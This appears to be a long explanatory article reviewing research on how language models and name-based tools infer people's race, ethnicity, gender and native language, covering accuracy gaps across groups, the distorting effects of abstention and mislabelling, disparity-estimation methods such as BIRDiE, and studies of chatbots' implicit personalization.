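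Dasanaike then tested less prominent people, using four categories: the two above, "other backward classes", and everyone else. Gemini correctly classified 74.0% of names in land records from the state of Bihar and 57.0% of village council heads in Rajasthan. For Scheduled Castes alone, the figures were 97.3% and 48.0%. Names in Bihar often include a caste surname such as Paswan or Dusadh, which names in Rajasthan often lack. For Scheduled Tribes, Gemini did better in Rajasthan (72.0%) than in Bihar (58.7%).

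Accuracy therefore depends on how distinctive a group's names are. A high score can make a group look sharply bounded, which is part of what psychologists mean by seeing a group as natural. But the Scheduled Castes of Bihar are not a more natural group than those of Rajasthan. A community can have its own worship, marriage customs and politics, yet a classifier may rarely identify its members because they give their children the same names as their neighbours.

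### Dialect

Dialect usually gives weaker evidence than a distinctive name because people outside a group often use the same forms. In the Reddit posts about hip-hop that Caplan and colleagues counted, features of African American Vernacular English were only about 1.6 times as common among Black users as among others. If Black users had written 10% of the posts, finding such a feature in a post would raise the probability that a Black user wrote it only from 10% to about 15%.

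Some ways of speaking belong to no single ethnic group. Straattaal, a Dutch street language, is a "multiethnolect", meaning that young people of several ethnic backgrounds speak it. A classifier that treated Straattaal as a sign of Moroccan or Surinamese ancestry would mislabel many of its speakers.

Models also differ in how well they handle the relevant words and names, and a model that works in a language may not have learned its speakers' associations. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) reports two preliminary checks. In the first, the researchers kept only models that correctly defined at least 15% of a set of Straattaal words, and eight passed. In the second, models rated the ethnic background that 80 names suggested. The ratings from GEITje-7B-ultra, a Dutch-language model, had a correlation of −0.71 with those of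 human participants, where −1 would be a perfect reversal. The researchers dropped this model because its ratings differed little between names, and the differences ran opposite to those in the human ratings.

### Traces of a first language

People who write in a second language often carry over patterns from their first. Chinese has no articles, for example, so a Chinese speaker may leave out "the" in English. Native language identification is the task of inferring a writer's first language from such patterns.

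*Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Salle, 2023) was the first study to test whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could identify a writer's native language from their English. The test used 1,100 examination essays, 100 by native speakers of each of eleven languages. GPT-4 identified the correct language 91.7% of the time, a record for that test, compared with 9.1% for random guessing. It most often confused Hindi with Telugu, perhaps because speakers of both learn the English taught in India.

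When Zhang and Salle asked GPT-4 for its reasons, it gave some plausible ones. It traced "Is important understand" to the Italian "È importante capire", which also has no word for "it". But it invented others. In one case, it said the writer had spelled "interest" as "interest" and cited this as evidence of a German speaker. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

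Ng and Markov (2024), in *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification*, found that five smaller models that anyone can download scored only 14% to 57% on the same test without training on labelled essays. With that training, one of them, Gemma, rose from 13.6% to 90.3%. The gap between GPT-4 and the smaller models before this training made Ng and Markov suspect that GPT-4 might have already seen the essays.

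More recent work reaches higher accuracy and partly answers that suspicion. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, don't ask the model to name a language. They tell it that an English learner whose first language is, say, Turkish wrote the text that follows, and measure how well the model predicts the essay. They repeat this for every candidate language ℓ and choose the one with the highest score:

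S(ℓ) = Σ log p(xₜ | ℓ, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the next word or piece of a word, and p is the probability the model assigns to it given the description of the author and the earlier text. The researchers masked names, places, nationalities and non-English words to remove obvious hints.

With the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the method was right for 96.0% of examination essays in nine languages, 92.0% of essays from a writing-practice website, and 84.1% of transcripts of spoken English by speakers of six languages. The last two collections were not public when Meta released the model, so memorisation can't explain those results. With the 8-billion-parameter version, asking directly for the language was only about half as accurate as this method. A model's direct answers can therefore understate how much information about background it has learned.

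The method needs enough text, and accuracy often rose most as texts grew from 50 to 150 words. A ten-word message like the one about Diwali contains little grammar to judge, and Zhang and Salle found that GPT models often declined to answer for texts of fewer than 100 characters.

Editing can remove many traces of a writer's first language. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on increasingly edited versions of 450 essays by learners from nine first-language backgrounds. GPT-4o identified the writer's first language in 88.9% of the original essays. After human experts corrected only the errors, accuracy was still 85.1%, so mistakes can't be the only cue. Accuracy fell to 64.9% when an AI assistant corrected the grammar more freely, and to 28.7% when the assistant rewrote the text.

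One Hindi speaker's essay repeated the phrase "As we know", which fits a pattern linguists have described in Indian English. GPT-4o still identified the writer as a Hindi speaker after the corrections, but once the rewrite removed most of these phrases, it guessed Chinese with low confidence. People who polish their English with a chatbot may therefore become harder to classify even though their background has not changed.

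### Topics and habits

The topic of a text can reveal more about the writer than the style does, but topic is also easier to fake or misread. A model hardly needs grammatical traces to identify a German student who mentions the Abitur, the German school-leaving examination. Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, tested what happens when topic and grammar point to different native languages.

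One study took 440 essays of about 350 words by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers and added a postscript of a couple of sentences to each. In one version, the author claimed to start the day with a quick espresso standing at the bar and objected to cappuccinos in the afternoon. The prompt told the models to ignore cultural references and judge only the language. On the original essays, Llama 3.3 scored 96.5 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to each language. When the postscript expressed a stereotype of a different nationality from the author's, the score fell to 31.0, not far above chance.

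Masking names and places protected the models from a misleading signature but not from the stereotypes, which usually contained no names or places. Splitting up the task worked better. The researchers used separate prompts, which did not mention native languages, to have the model analyse grammar, vocabulary and idiom. The model then chose a language from those reports alone, without the essay. With this method, Llama 3.3 scored 73.7 on the original essays and 73.1 with the misleading stereotypes. The researchers suggest that cultural hints already in the essays accounted for part of the original score of 96.5.

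### From a score to a person

These scores show a statistical link between cues and labels in a particular sample, but how often a label is correct can differ greatly in another population. Suppose a classifier finds 73% of Asian voters, as Gemini did in Florida, and wrongly labels 2% of everyone else as Asian (an invented figure). About 92% of the people it labels Asian would be Asian in a sample that is one-quarter Asian, compared with about 43% in a county where 2% of voters are Asian.

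Even a strong cue may indicate something other than the identity a classifier is meant to label. Among Lebanese voters whom Chasalow and colleagues' method rated about 98% likely to be Armenian Orthodox, only 75% were. Most of the others were Armenian Catholics or Protestants, because the surnames indicate Armenian ancestry, not denomination. Similarly, correctly identifying Hindi as a writer's first language does not show whether she thinks of herself as Indian, Hindu, Bihari or Canadian.

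A correct label does not explain what a person does. A woman who takes her husband's surname may get a different BISG estimate, though nothing else about her has changed. Explaining a habit by a label can also be circular if the label was inferred from that habit. If a model infers from a remark about espresso that Marco is Italian, and someone then says that he drinks espresso because he is Italian, his espresso drinking is both the evidence for the label and the behaviour the label is supposed to explain.

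## Who is misclassified or left unlabelled, and how that distorts findings

Suppose a group makes up 2% of a town of 10,000 people. A classifier finds 90% of the group's members and correctly excludes 95% of everyone else. It labels 180 of the 200 members, but also 490 of the other 9,800 residents. Only 180 of the 670 people with the label, about 27%, belong to the group, and counting the labels would make the group seem more than three times its real size. Yet the classifier is right about 9,490 residents, so its accuracy is 94.9%. A program that never used the label would score 98%, because it would be wrong only about the 200 members.

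Overall accuracy depends mostly on the largest groups. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested several tools on North Carolina voters who had stated their race when they registered. One tool, WRU, when using surnames alone, would label about 80% of people correctly in a population with the racial make-up of the United States. But it correctly labelled 96% of white voters and only 17% of Black voters, and it labelled 82% of Black voters white. Another tool, rethnicity, correctly labelled 66% of white voters and 72% of Black voters, and its overall accuracy would be 70% at the same national proportions. A researcher choosing between the two by overall accuracy would therefore pick WRU, despite its errors on Black voters.

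### Whose names the tools get wrong

*What's in a Name?* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) found such gaps earlier. It compared the race and gender that 19,924 authors of social science articles reported in a survey with the guesses of widely used tools that infer them from names. For race, overall accuracy ranged from 47% to 86%, depending on the tool. The tools misclassified fewer than 10% of white, Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean authors, but between 55% and 80% of Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African authors. For Black authors from highly educated families, the error rate was 80%.

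The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, misgendered only 4.6% of authors overall, but it misgendered about 43% of Chinese women and every nonbinary author. The race tools seldom failed on Chinese names, so a name can be good evidence of one identity and poor evidence of another. One reason for the gender errors, according to *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026), is that different Chinese names can have the same spelling in Latin letters, even when the original characters would suggest a man or a woman.

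The choice of labels also affects who is misclassified. *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin* (2023) reports that NamSor, a commercial naming tool, identified most Polish, Pakistani and Vietnamese names correctly. It did poorly on Nepalese and Tanzanian names and did not recognise names from some countries at all, mainly those in Latin America. This may be because surnames such as García are common in both Spain and Latin America. In North Carolina, by contrast, most of the tools did well on Hispanic voters, because "Hispanic" covers all of these countries.

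In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues criticise the common practice of giving everyone who shares a name the most likely label for that name. If 60% of people named Miaoran are women and a researcher labels all of them female, the other 40% are mislabelled. Collecting data on more people named Miaoran doesn't help, because the error doesn't average out.

According to Dasanaike, BISG systematically labels members of minorities as white when they live in wealthier neighbourhoods, and language models reduce this bias. If a group's better-off members are classified as something else, those who keep the label will look poorer than the group really is, and the result will look like evidence for a stereotype.

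### Accuracy when a tool labels only some people

Pipal and colleagues wanted to know whether language models would solve these problems. They compared three models with seven older tools: Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba that they ran on a laptop. The models could answer "Unknown", and sometimes they refused to classify a person at all. The researchers therefore reported three figures for each tool. Coverage is the share of people who get a usable label. Accuracy among the labelled is the share of those labels that are correct. Total accuracy counts everyone, including people without a label:

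total accuracy = coverage × accuracy among the labelled

The main study used 17,998 voters who described themselves as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Haiku labelled 50.5% of them, and 89.3% of those labels were correct, so its total accuracy was 0.505 × 0.893, or about 45%. The table compares Haiku with other tools, and the last column gives the share of all Black voters each tool labelled correctly.

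| Tool | Coverage | Accuracy among the labelled | Total accuracy | Black voters labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 71.2% | 44.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 49.3% |
| pyethnicity | 100.0% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 64.1% |
| WRU, surname and neighbourhood | 99.6% | 74.1% | 73.8% | 62.5% |
| WRU, surname only | 99.9% | 63.5% | 63.4% | 16.6% |

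Haiku has the highest accuracy on the voters it labels but the lowest across all voters. Its lead over pyethnicity, an older tool trained on voter files, comes from leaving difficult names unlabelled. On the voters both tools labelled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time and Haiku 89.3%. When the researchers kept only the most confident half of pyethnicity's labels, to match Haiku's coverage, its accuracy rose to 94.1%.

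The language models also misclassified many of the same names as the older tools. When they labelled a name that pyethnicity had got wrong, they were right only 11% to 21% of the time. This fits the view of Lockhart and colleagues that name-based tools are nearing a limit that more reference data can't overcome, because some names carry little information about race.

The other two studies show that the results depend on the population. In one, the tools guessed the gender associated with 10,000 Chinese names written in Latin letters, deliberately including many ambiguous ones. Haiku labelled 8.2% of the names, Gemini 28.4%, and genderize.io 79.3%. Haiku's labels matched the name's majority gender more often than genderize.io's did (85.1% versus 70.4%), but on the 735 names that both labelled, the two tools matched it equally often.

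The remaining study used 300 authors cited in political science journals, whose race a research assistant had judged from public profiles. Haiku was 89.5% accurate and Gemini 88.7%, compared with 71.0% for pyethnicity. Pyethnicity's strong result on the voters may therefore be partly due to its training on similar data. The sample deliberately included many hard cases. After the researchers weighted it to represent cited authors in general, Haiku and the surname-only version of WRU were almost equally accurate, at 94.3% and 94.6%, and each labelled about two-thirds of the authors.

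### Who went unlabelled

Haiku left 75.0% of Black voters and 67.5% of white voters unlabelled, compared with 29.4% of Asian and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. When it labelled someone Black, it was right 95.8% of the time, the highest rate of any tool. But it used the label so rarely that a researcher relying on it would conclude that 9.7% of the sample was Black, when the true figure was 25%.

Small changes to the request greatly changed the share of people who were labelled. In a test on 2,000 voters, Haiku labelled 53.8% when given a full name. Coverage fell to 31.1% when the voter's county was added, although this should have made the task easier. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the longer description looked more like a question about an identifiable individual, which safety training may teach a model to refuse. In a smaller test with 200 names, asking for a person's "ethnic or cultural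 background" produced a usable label for only 1% of them. Two other wordings raised coverage to 82%, but accuracy among those labelled fell from 80% to about 60%.

The standard instruction also described everyone, including the voters, as an academic author, which could have influenced the models' guesses. It offered "Unknown" as an answer, whereas Dasanaike's prompt allowed only the listed categories. How often a model abstains therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

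Missing labels can distort a result even when a tool labels everyone else correctly. In the sample, white voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters (54.4 versus 50.1), but Haiku's labels gave a gap of about 10.3 years, an error of 6.0 years. The researchers recalculated the gap among only the voters Haiku had labelled, using their stated race instead of Haiku's labels. The gap was still 4.4 years too large because of who was missing. Wrong labels accounted for the remaining 1.6 years of error.

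Most of the distortion came from Black voters whom Haiku labelled "Unknown". They were 55.0 years old on average, so excluding them made the remaining Black voters look younger and exaggerated the age gap between Black and white voters. Haiku may have recognised younger Black Americans more easily because distinctive first names are more common in that group, but the study couldn't confirm this.

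### How wrong labels shrink a real difference

Wrong labels often have the opposite effect and make groups look more alike. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80% of group A and 30% of group B own their homes. A classifier gives a random 20% of each group the other group's label. The people labelled A are now 80% real members of A and 20% members of B:

- Measured rate for A: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%
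- Measured rate for B: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%

The classifier labels 80% of people in each group correctly, but the measured gap is 30 points instead of 50. If the groups are equal in size and a share e of each gets the wrong label at random, the gap shrinks to (1 − 2e) times its true size. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error but would not correct this bias.

Pipal and colleagues measured this effect on party registration. In their sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. When the researchers used each tool's most likely label, every tool understated the gap, by between 36% and 65%. Haiku's labels came closest, with a gap of about 34 points, while Qwen's gave about 18. An organisation that used such labels to look for discrimination could easily mistake a serious disparity for a minor one.

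Haiku thus exaggerated the age gap and understated the registration gap in the same sample. Using pyethnicity's labels where Haiku gave none almost completely corrected the age gap but made the registration gap even smaller, because the added labels included more mistakes. Researchers who know only a tool's accuracy can't tell in which direction it will bias a particular finding.

### Estimating a gap without choosing a label for each person

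Many tools give probabilities as well as labels. In a method called weighting, a person with a 60% probability of being Black counts as 0.6 of a person in the Black average, and the remaining 0.4 counts toward other groups. Weighting can understate a gap between groups even more than giving each person the most likely label.

An invented example with two surnames shows why. Suppose 20% of white voters and 70% of Black voters in a town are Democrats. Of the thousand voters with the first surname, 90% are white and 10% are Black. Of the thousand with the second, 40% are white and 60% are Black. The researcher knows the racial makeup of each surname group but not the race of any voter or the party rates by race. The voter file shows that 25% of people with the first surname and 50% of people with the second are Democrats.

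Taking the most likely label means treating everyone with the first surname as white and everyone with the second as Black. Weighting spreads each person across both averages, so Black Democrats raise the estimate for white voters too. The researcher can instead ask which white rate w and Black rate b would produce both of the observed figures:

0.9w + 0.1b = 25%

0.4w + 0.6b = 50%

The only solution is w = 20% and b = 70%, which are the true rates.

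| Method | White voters | Black voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely label | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0 |
| Weighting | 32.7% | 46.4% | 13.7 |
| Solving the equations | 20.0% | 70.0% | 50.0 |

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a method called BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation). Real data contain thousands of surnames, many with few holders, and solving the equations directly can produce impossible results, such as a rate below zero. BIRDiE therefore fits a statistical model in repeated steps. It starts from BISG probabilities, estimates the rates for each group, uses those rates to update each person's probabilities, and repeats until the rates settle.

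McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters whose race they knew. The true gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters was 54.6 points. Assigning each voter the most likely label gave an estimate of 32.5 points, weighting gave 24.1, and two versions of BIRDiE gave 47.9 and 48.5. In the newer sample, the true gap was 52.9 points, and Pipal and colleagues estimated it at 54.1 using BIRDiE with BISG probabilities based on surname and county. Weighting understated that gap by 58% to 81%.

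BIRDiE assumes that, among people of the same race who live in the same place, a surname gives no further information about the outcome. McCartan and colleagues point out that this fails if a decision-maker discriminates by name, for instance when a lender turns people down because their surnames sound foreign. Like the assumption behind BISG, it can also fail within a broad category such as "Asian" if outcomes differ between, for example, people of Indian and Vietnamese descent. Researchers can reduce this second problem by sorting surnames into finer groups where possible, but they can't fully check the assumption when race is unknown.

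When Pipal and colleagues let party rates differ between counties and used probabilities from surnames alone, BIRDiE missed the gap by up to 12 points. With more precise probabilities based on neighbourhoods, no version missed it by more than about 2 points. Their evidence covers only one state and two outcomes. BIRDiE also needs probabilities for each person, which are hard to obtain in countries without suitable records.

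Adding the language models' answers to BISG raised its accuracy from 74.1% to between 77.9% and 79.4%, but did not demonstrably improve BIRDiE's estimates of the gaps. One likely reason is that the language models use the same surnames as BISG. Combining the two as if they were independent counts that evidence twice and pushes the probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

### What abstention prevents and what it hides

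For some people, the best result a classifier can give is no label. The North Carolina sample included another 2,000 voters outside the four main categories. Most had chosen "Other", and the rest were American Indian or multiracial. Pyethnicity labelled them all, and every label was wrong because none of its categories fitted. Haiku left 65% of them unlabelled. An "Unknown" can also show people using the data that a name is weak evidence.

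A confidence limit also leaves many people unlabelled whom the tool would have labelled correctly. Sebo and colleagues tested gender-labelling tools on 11,999 marathon finishers. When they accepted NamSor's labels only at a confidence of at least 90%, errors among the labelled runners fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but the share of all runners with either a wrong label or no label rose from 4.8% to 21.7%. Even without a confidence limit, NamSor's error rate was 12.8% for runners from Asia and 0.4% for runners from Europe.

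A single confidence threshold can exclude some groups much more than others. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021) explains that names typical of some racial groups are more informative than others and so pass the threshold more easily. In the United States, this inflates the estimated share of white authors. When Pipal and colleagues kept only the half of the North Carolina sample about whom surname-only WRU was most confident, its accuracy rose from 63.5% to 85.5%, but only 14.7% of Black voters remained.

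Letting a classifier skip uncertain cases doesn't always help the people it does label. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers on five collections of photographs, X-rays and texts. Skipping uncertain cases raised average accuracy in all five, but the groups with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others or even lost accuracy. On one language task, skipping half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest.

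This happens because a classifier that has learned a misleading shortcut can be confident and wrong. Patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients who don't have one. When it discards uncertain cases, it will still keep many of its mistakes about those patients. None of these tests involved ethnicity, but a surname that is common among white people could mislead a classifier about Black people in the same way.

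When a group is missing from the data, its problems can go unnoticed. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* (2026) cites a Scottish case in which poor ethnicity records in the health service hid a 68% higher risk of COVID-19 among White Gypsy/Travellers. No language model was involved, but a classifier that often abstains on a small group could leave a similar gap in the data.

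Forcing an answer would count the unlabelled people, but often under the wrong label. Among the voters Haiku left unlabelled, pyethnicity correctly labelled 60% of Black voters, 47% of Asian voters and 43% of Hispanic voters. Pipal and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report coverage separately for each group and check the results against a smaller sample of people whose identity they know. Researchers can use that sample to see whether the unlabelled people differ from the rest of their group in the outcome under study, just as the unlabelled Black voters were older.

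## How chatbots guess a user's background without being asked

BISG and competing methods return a label at a researcher's request. A chatbot can respond to the same cues when its user asks for something else, such as dinner ideas, and adjust its answer to a background the user never stated. Researchers call this implicit personalization.

In the usual account, a chatbot guesses a user's background and adjusts its answer in three steps. First, a cue enters the conversation. The user may mention a festival, write in a dialect, or paste in an email with a signature. The cue may also come from an earlier conversation, because many chatbots store facts about their users and add them to later prompts. Pawar, Arora and colleagues note in *Presumed Cultural Identity* (2025) that OpenAI found the most common of these stored facts is the user's name. Second, the cue changes the model's activations,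 the long lists of numbers it calculates as it processes text, so that they represent an assumed identity. Third, the activations change which words the model is likely to produce, and therefore its answer.

Anyone can check whether a cue changes a chatbot's answers by comparing answers with and without it, but it is harder to establish that the chatbot inferred an identity from the cue.

### What a first name changes

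Pawar and colleagues tested how a user's first name affects the answers of five models. They used Facebook data to choose 30 popular names for each of 30 countries, 900 in all. Each prompt gave the user's name and asked for suggestions about food and drink, clothing or traditions, without mentioning a country. They also asked the same questions without a name. Another language model judged whether each answer favoured one culture, looking mainly at the first suggestion. Its judgments matched human judgments on 91% of a sample of 300 answers.

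Even without a name, the answers leaned towards a few countries, including the United States, Türkiye, China and Italy. The researchers therefore subtracted this default:

name effect = share of answers favouring a culture with the name − share without it

Names raised the average share from about 0.1% to 5% for questions about clothing, and from 6.1% to 9.8% for questions about traditions. Korean, Japanese, Indian and Russian names had particularly strong effects. With Canadian, Swedish and Swiss names, some models gave fewer suggestions from those countries than with no name.

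The table shows the effect of some names that are common in several countries.

| Name | Largest effect | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Jun | Japan 19.5% | China 10.1%, Philippines 2.8% |
| Fabio | Italy 14.6% | Switzerland 1.1% |
| Juan | Mexico 13.9% | United States 11.3%, Spain 6.2%, Peru 3.0% |
| James | United States 12.2% | United Kingdom 5.5%, Ireland 3.4%, Canada 0.6% |
| Ali | Türkiye 7.3% | Iran 4.7%, Morocco 3.5%, Egypt 2.2% |

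A Filipino named Jun is more likely to get Japanese suggestions than Filipino ones. The models could often list several possible origins for such a name. When Pawar and colleagues asked them to list countries for each name and then pick one, the models listed Canada but picked another country for 92.5% of Canadian names, most often the United States. For Italian names the figure was 20%. A model that must pick one culture has the same problem as a single-label classifier, and it tends to pick the country with the most text.

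Most answers did not favour the presumed culture, even for Jun. When an answer did, the test could not show whether the model had represented the user as Japanese or had simply linked the word "Jun" to sushi.

### Probes and surprisal

To tell these apart, researchers look at the activations. One common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a list of weights for each group. If h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, the probe gives group c the score:

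score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

A linear probe calculates a score for each group by multiplying each of the language model's activations by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. It then predicts the group with the highest score. If it often predicts correctly for new text, the activations must contain information about the group.

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is to the model:

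surprisal = −log p(word)

Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "I think the race of this user is". If it gives "Asian" a probability of 20% and "Hispanic" 5%, their surprisals (the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities) are about 1.6 and 3.0, so the more likely word has the lower surprisal.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used both tools on 14,000 simulated conversations. They tested three open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, with simulated users from 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status. After an introduction, the user asked for advice six times. The user mentioned neutral things, such as bread, in some conversations and things stereotypically linked to one group, such as miso soup for Asian users, in others.

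The researchers trained the probes only on introductions, in which users either stated an identity or gave no information about it. So if a probe returned "Asian" after a conversation about miso soup, the activations had come to resemble those for a user who had said they were Asian. With Gemma, this happened in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of stereotypically Asian ones. With Llama, the figures were 0% and 24.6%.

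In reply to direct questions such as "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of answers. But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

The probe results need some caution. For each measurement, the researchers added the sentence about what "I think" the user's race is, which invites a guess, so the model may have guessed only then and not used the guess earlier. The probes could also return an identity without evidence for one. In neutral conversations with Llama and Gemma, they tended to classify the user as a child.

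### When the user has already said who they are

In other conversations, the user stated one identity and then discussed things associated with another. Stating an identity usually weakened the effect of the stereotypes but did not always remove it. With Gemma, the probe returned the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group only 24% to 39% for white users, non-binary users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. With Llama, it returned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

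The effect on the answers was narrower. Only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often, and only for gender. The increases ranged from 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points on questions that called for a personal answer.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the assumption by steering, which means changing the activations while the model is writing. They added the probe's weights for the stated group, multiplied by a factor N:

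h′ = h + N × w_c

At the end of the conversation, the stated group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of cases, and in all cases for many groups. The factor N had to be moderate, because when it was very large the model wrote only the group's name.

Steering was much less useful for people who had not stated an identity. When the researchers pushed the activations towards "no information", the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect questions. Replacing an assumed identity was easier than removing it. On this evidence, the Londoner from the Gujarati family might have to tell the chatbot about his background to stop it from guessing.

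### Information that may not affect the answer

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but only a further test can show whether the model uses it. The information can be there without affecting the model's output, just as a postmark shows where a letter was posted without affecting the letter's contents.

In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) told Gemma 3 to write introductions to research articles as a British or a Chinese academic, and collected 270 texts. A probe identified the assigned nationality from the model's activations with 96.8% accuracy. But a classifier given only the words of the texts did no better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in grammar, hedging or emphasis across the full texts. The activations could be expected to contain the nationality, since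 the prompt had stated it, but it is surprising that so little of it showed in the writing.

A cue can also change a chatbot's answer without any sign that the chatbot has assumed an identity. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, rewrote requests for advice into African American Vernacular English. When asked to infer the user's race from these requests, OLMo 2 never answered "Black", yet the dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice. OLMo 2 may have responded to the wording alone.

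Changing a model's activations gives better evidence. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off selected internal features of Gemma 2. This reduced stereotyped links between demographic groups and professions, but the model could still recognise the group a name suggested. Recognising a group and stereotyping it are therefore at least partly separate processes. They could not always be separated cleanly, since removing some of the features made bias worse for stereotypes about education.

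### From an internal signal to a list of films

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) connected all three steps in one experiment. They had GPT-4o write 50 sets of matched conversations. In one version, each of the user's five turns contained a cue to the same race, gender or age group, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, an African American holiday. The neutral version replaced the cues with harmless filler. Both versions ended with the same request for five films, and neither named a group.

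The researchers gave these conversations to five open models and measured the change in the recommendations in two ways. They compared the plots of the films, and they counted how many of the films GPT-4o judged to be associated with the group. Inside the model, they measured how far the cues had moved the activations:

signal = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ ÷ ‖A(request alone)‖

Here A is the list of activations at the end of the request, and the double bars stand for the overall size of a list. Yan and colleagues measured this at the layers through which the cue most influenced the answer.

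Conversations with a larger signal generally changed the films more. The correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, reached 0.87 for Asian cues on Llama 3. For Black cues, it ranged across the five models from 0.49 to 0.82 when the researchers compared plots, and from 0.72 to 0.85 when they counted associated films. The correlation was usually weak where the films hardly changed.

Real users often give cues to several identities at once. When a conversation suggested two identities (race and gender, race and age, or gender and age), the plots changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate effects. In rare cases, which differed between models, one cue also changed the effect of another. On Llama 3, cues that the user was Black rather than White raised the share of race-associated films by 26 points when other cues suggested a woman, but by 10 points when they suggested a man.

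This experiment still does not prove that the models assumed an identity. A model might suggest films about Black families to a user who has just mentioned Kwanzaa because it is continuing the topic, just as it might suggest films about the sea to a user who has mentioned sailing. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these two explanations.

### Who is the default user?

Cues associated with Black users changed the films that all five models recommended, while cues associated with White users did not significantly change any model's recommendations. One explanation is that the models were already recommending the films they would give a White user.

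Tonneau and colleagues found more direct evidence of such a default when they asked three models to infer the race of users who had given no cue, with "Black", "White" and "Unknown" as the possible answers. Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 answered "White" for nearly everyone, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown". *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that scholars of race have long described whiteness as an unmarked norm that makes other identities look particular. GPT-5.2's answers suggest that a language model does not have to reproduce this norm, at least when a prompt asks about race and allows it to answer "Unknown".

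Differences in the cues could also explain part of the asymmetry. Kwanzaa points clearly to one group, whereas few foods or hobbies are distinctive of White Americans as a whole. A model might ignore weak cues without treating any group as the default. The film study can't rule this out, although Tonneau's results make a default plausible for at least some models.

If a chatbot assumes by default that users are White, the assumption affects both Black and White users. A Black user who gives no cues about their background gets answers meant for a White user, while one who gives cues may get film recommendations chosen by race. A White user can mention family, food and holidays and still get films chosen for other reasons. Someone comparing the two lists could easily conclude that group membership explains the tastes of Black users but not those of White users.

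### Removing the signal

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the signal caused the change. They averaged the differences between cued and neutral conversations to find a direction v in the activations, and then subtracted the part of h that lay along it:

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

Setting α to 1 deletes that part exactly. The researchers raised α as high as 5, which reverses the part and makes it four times as large, so "removal" only loosely describes their strongest results. At that setting, the share of race-associated films from Qwen3-8B fell by 12.8 points in conversations with cues to race and age, and by 9.2 points in those with cues to race and gender. Changing the activations in a random direction had almost no effect. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by at most 2.8 points.

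Removing one identity without affecting another was harder. The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and identity across three of the models. Films associated with the target group became significantly less common in seven combinations, and the other identity's share stayed the same in only three of those seven. On Mistral, removing gender lowered the share of gender-associated films by 16.9 points and left the share of race-associated films almost unchanged. On Qwen3-8B, when conversations contained cues to race and age, removing race lowered the shares for both by more than ten points.

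Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, offer a likely explanation for these guesses. They looked for traces of race and ethnicity in three open models and found them spread over many internal units, which differed between models. In clinical notes, explicit labels matched units linked to words such as "African" or "Asian". Indirect cues, such as a patient's language, matched units linked to countries such as Haiti or Russia. Some units associated with Black people were also linked to slavery, and some associated with Native Americans were also linked to colonisation.

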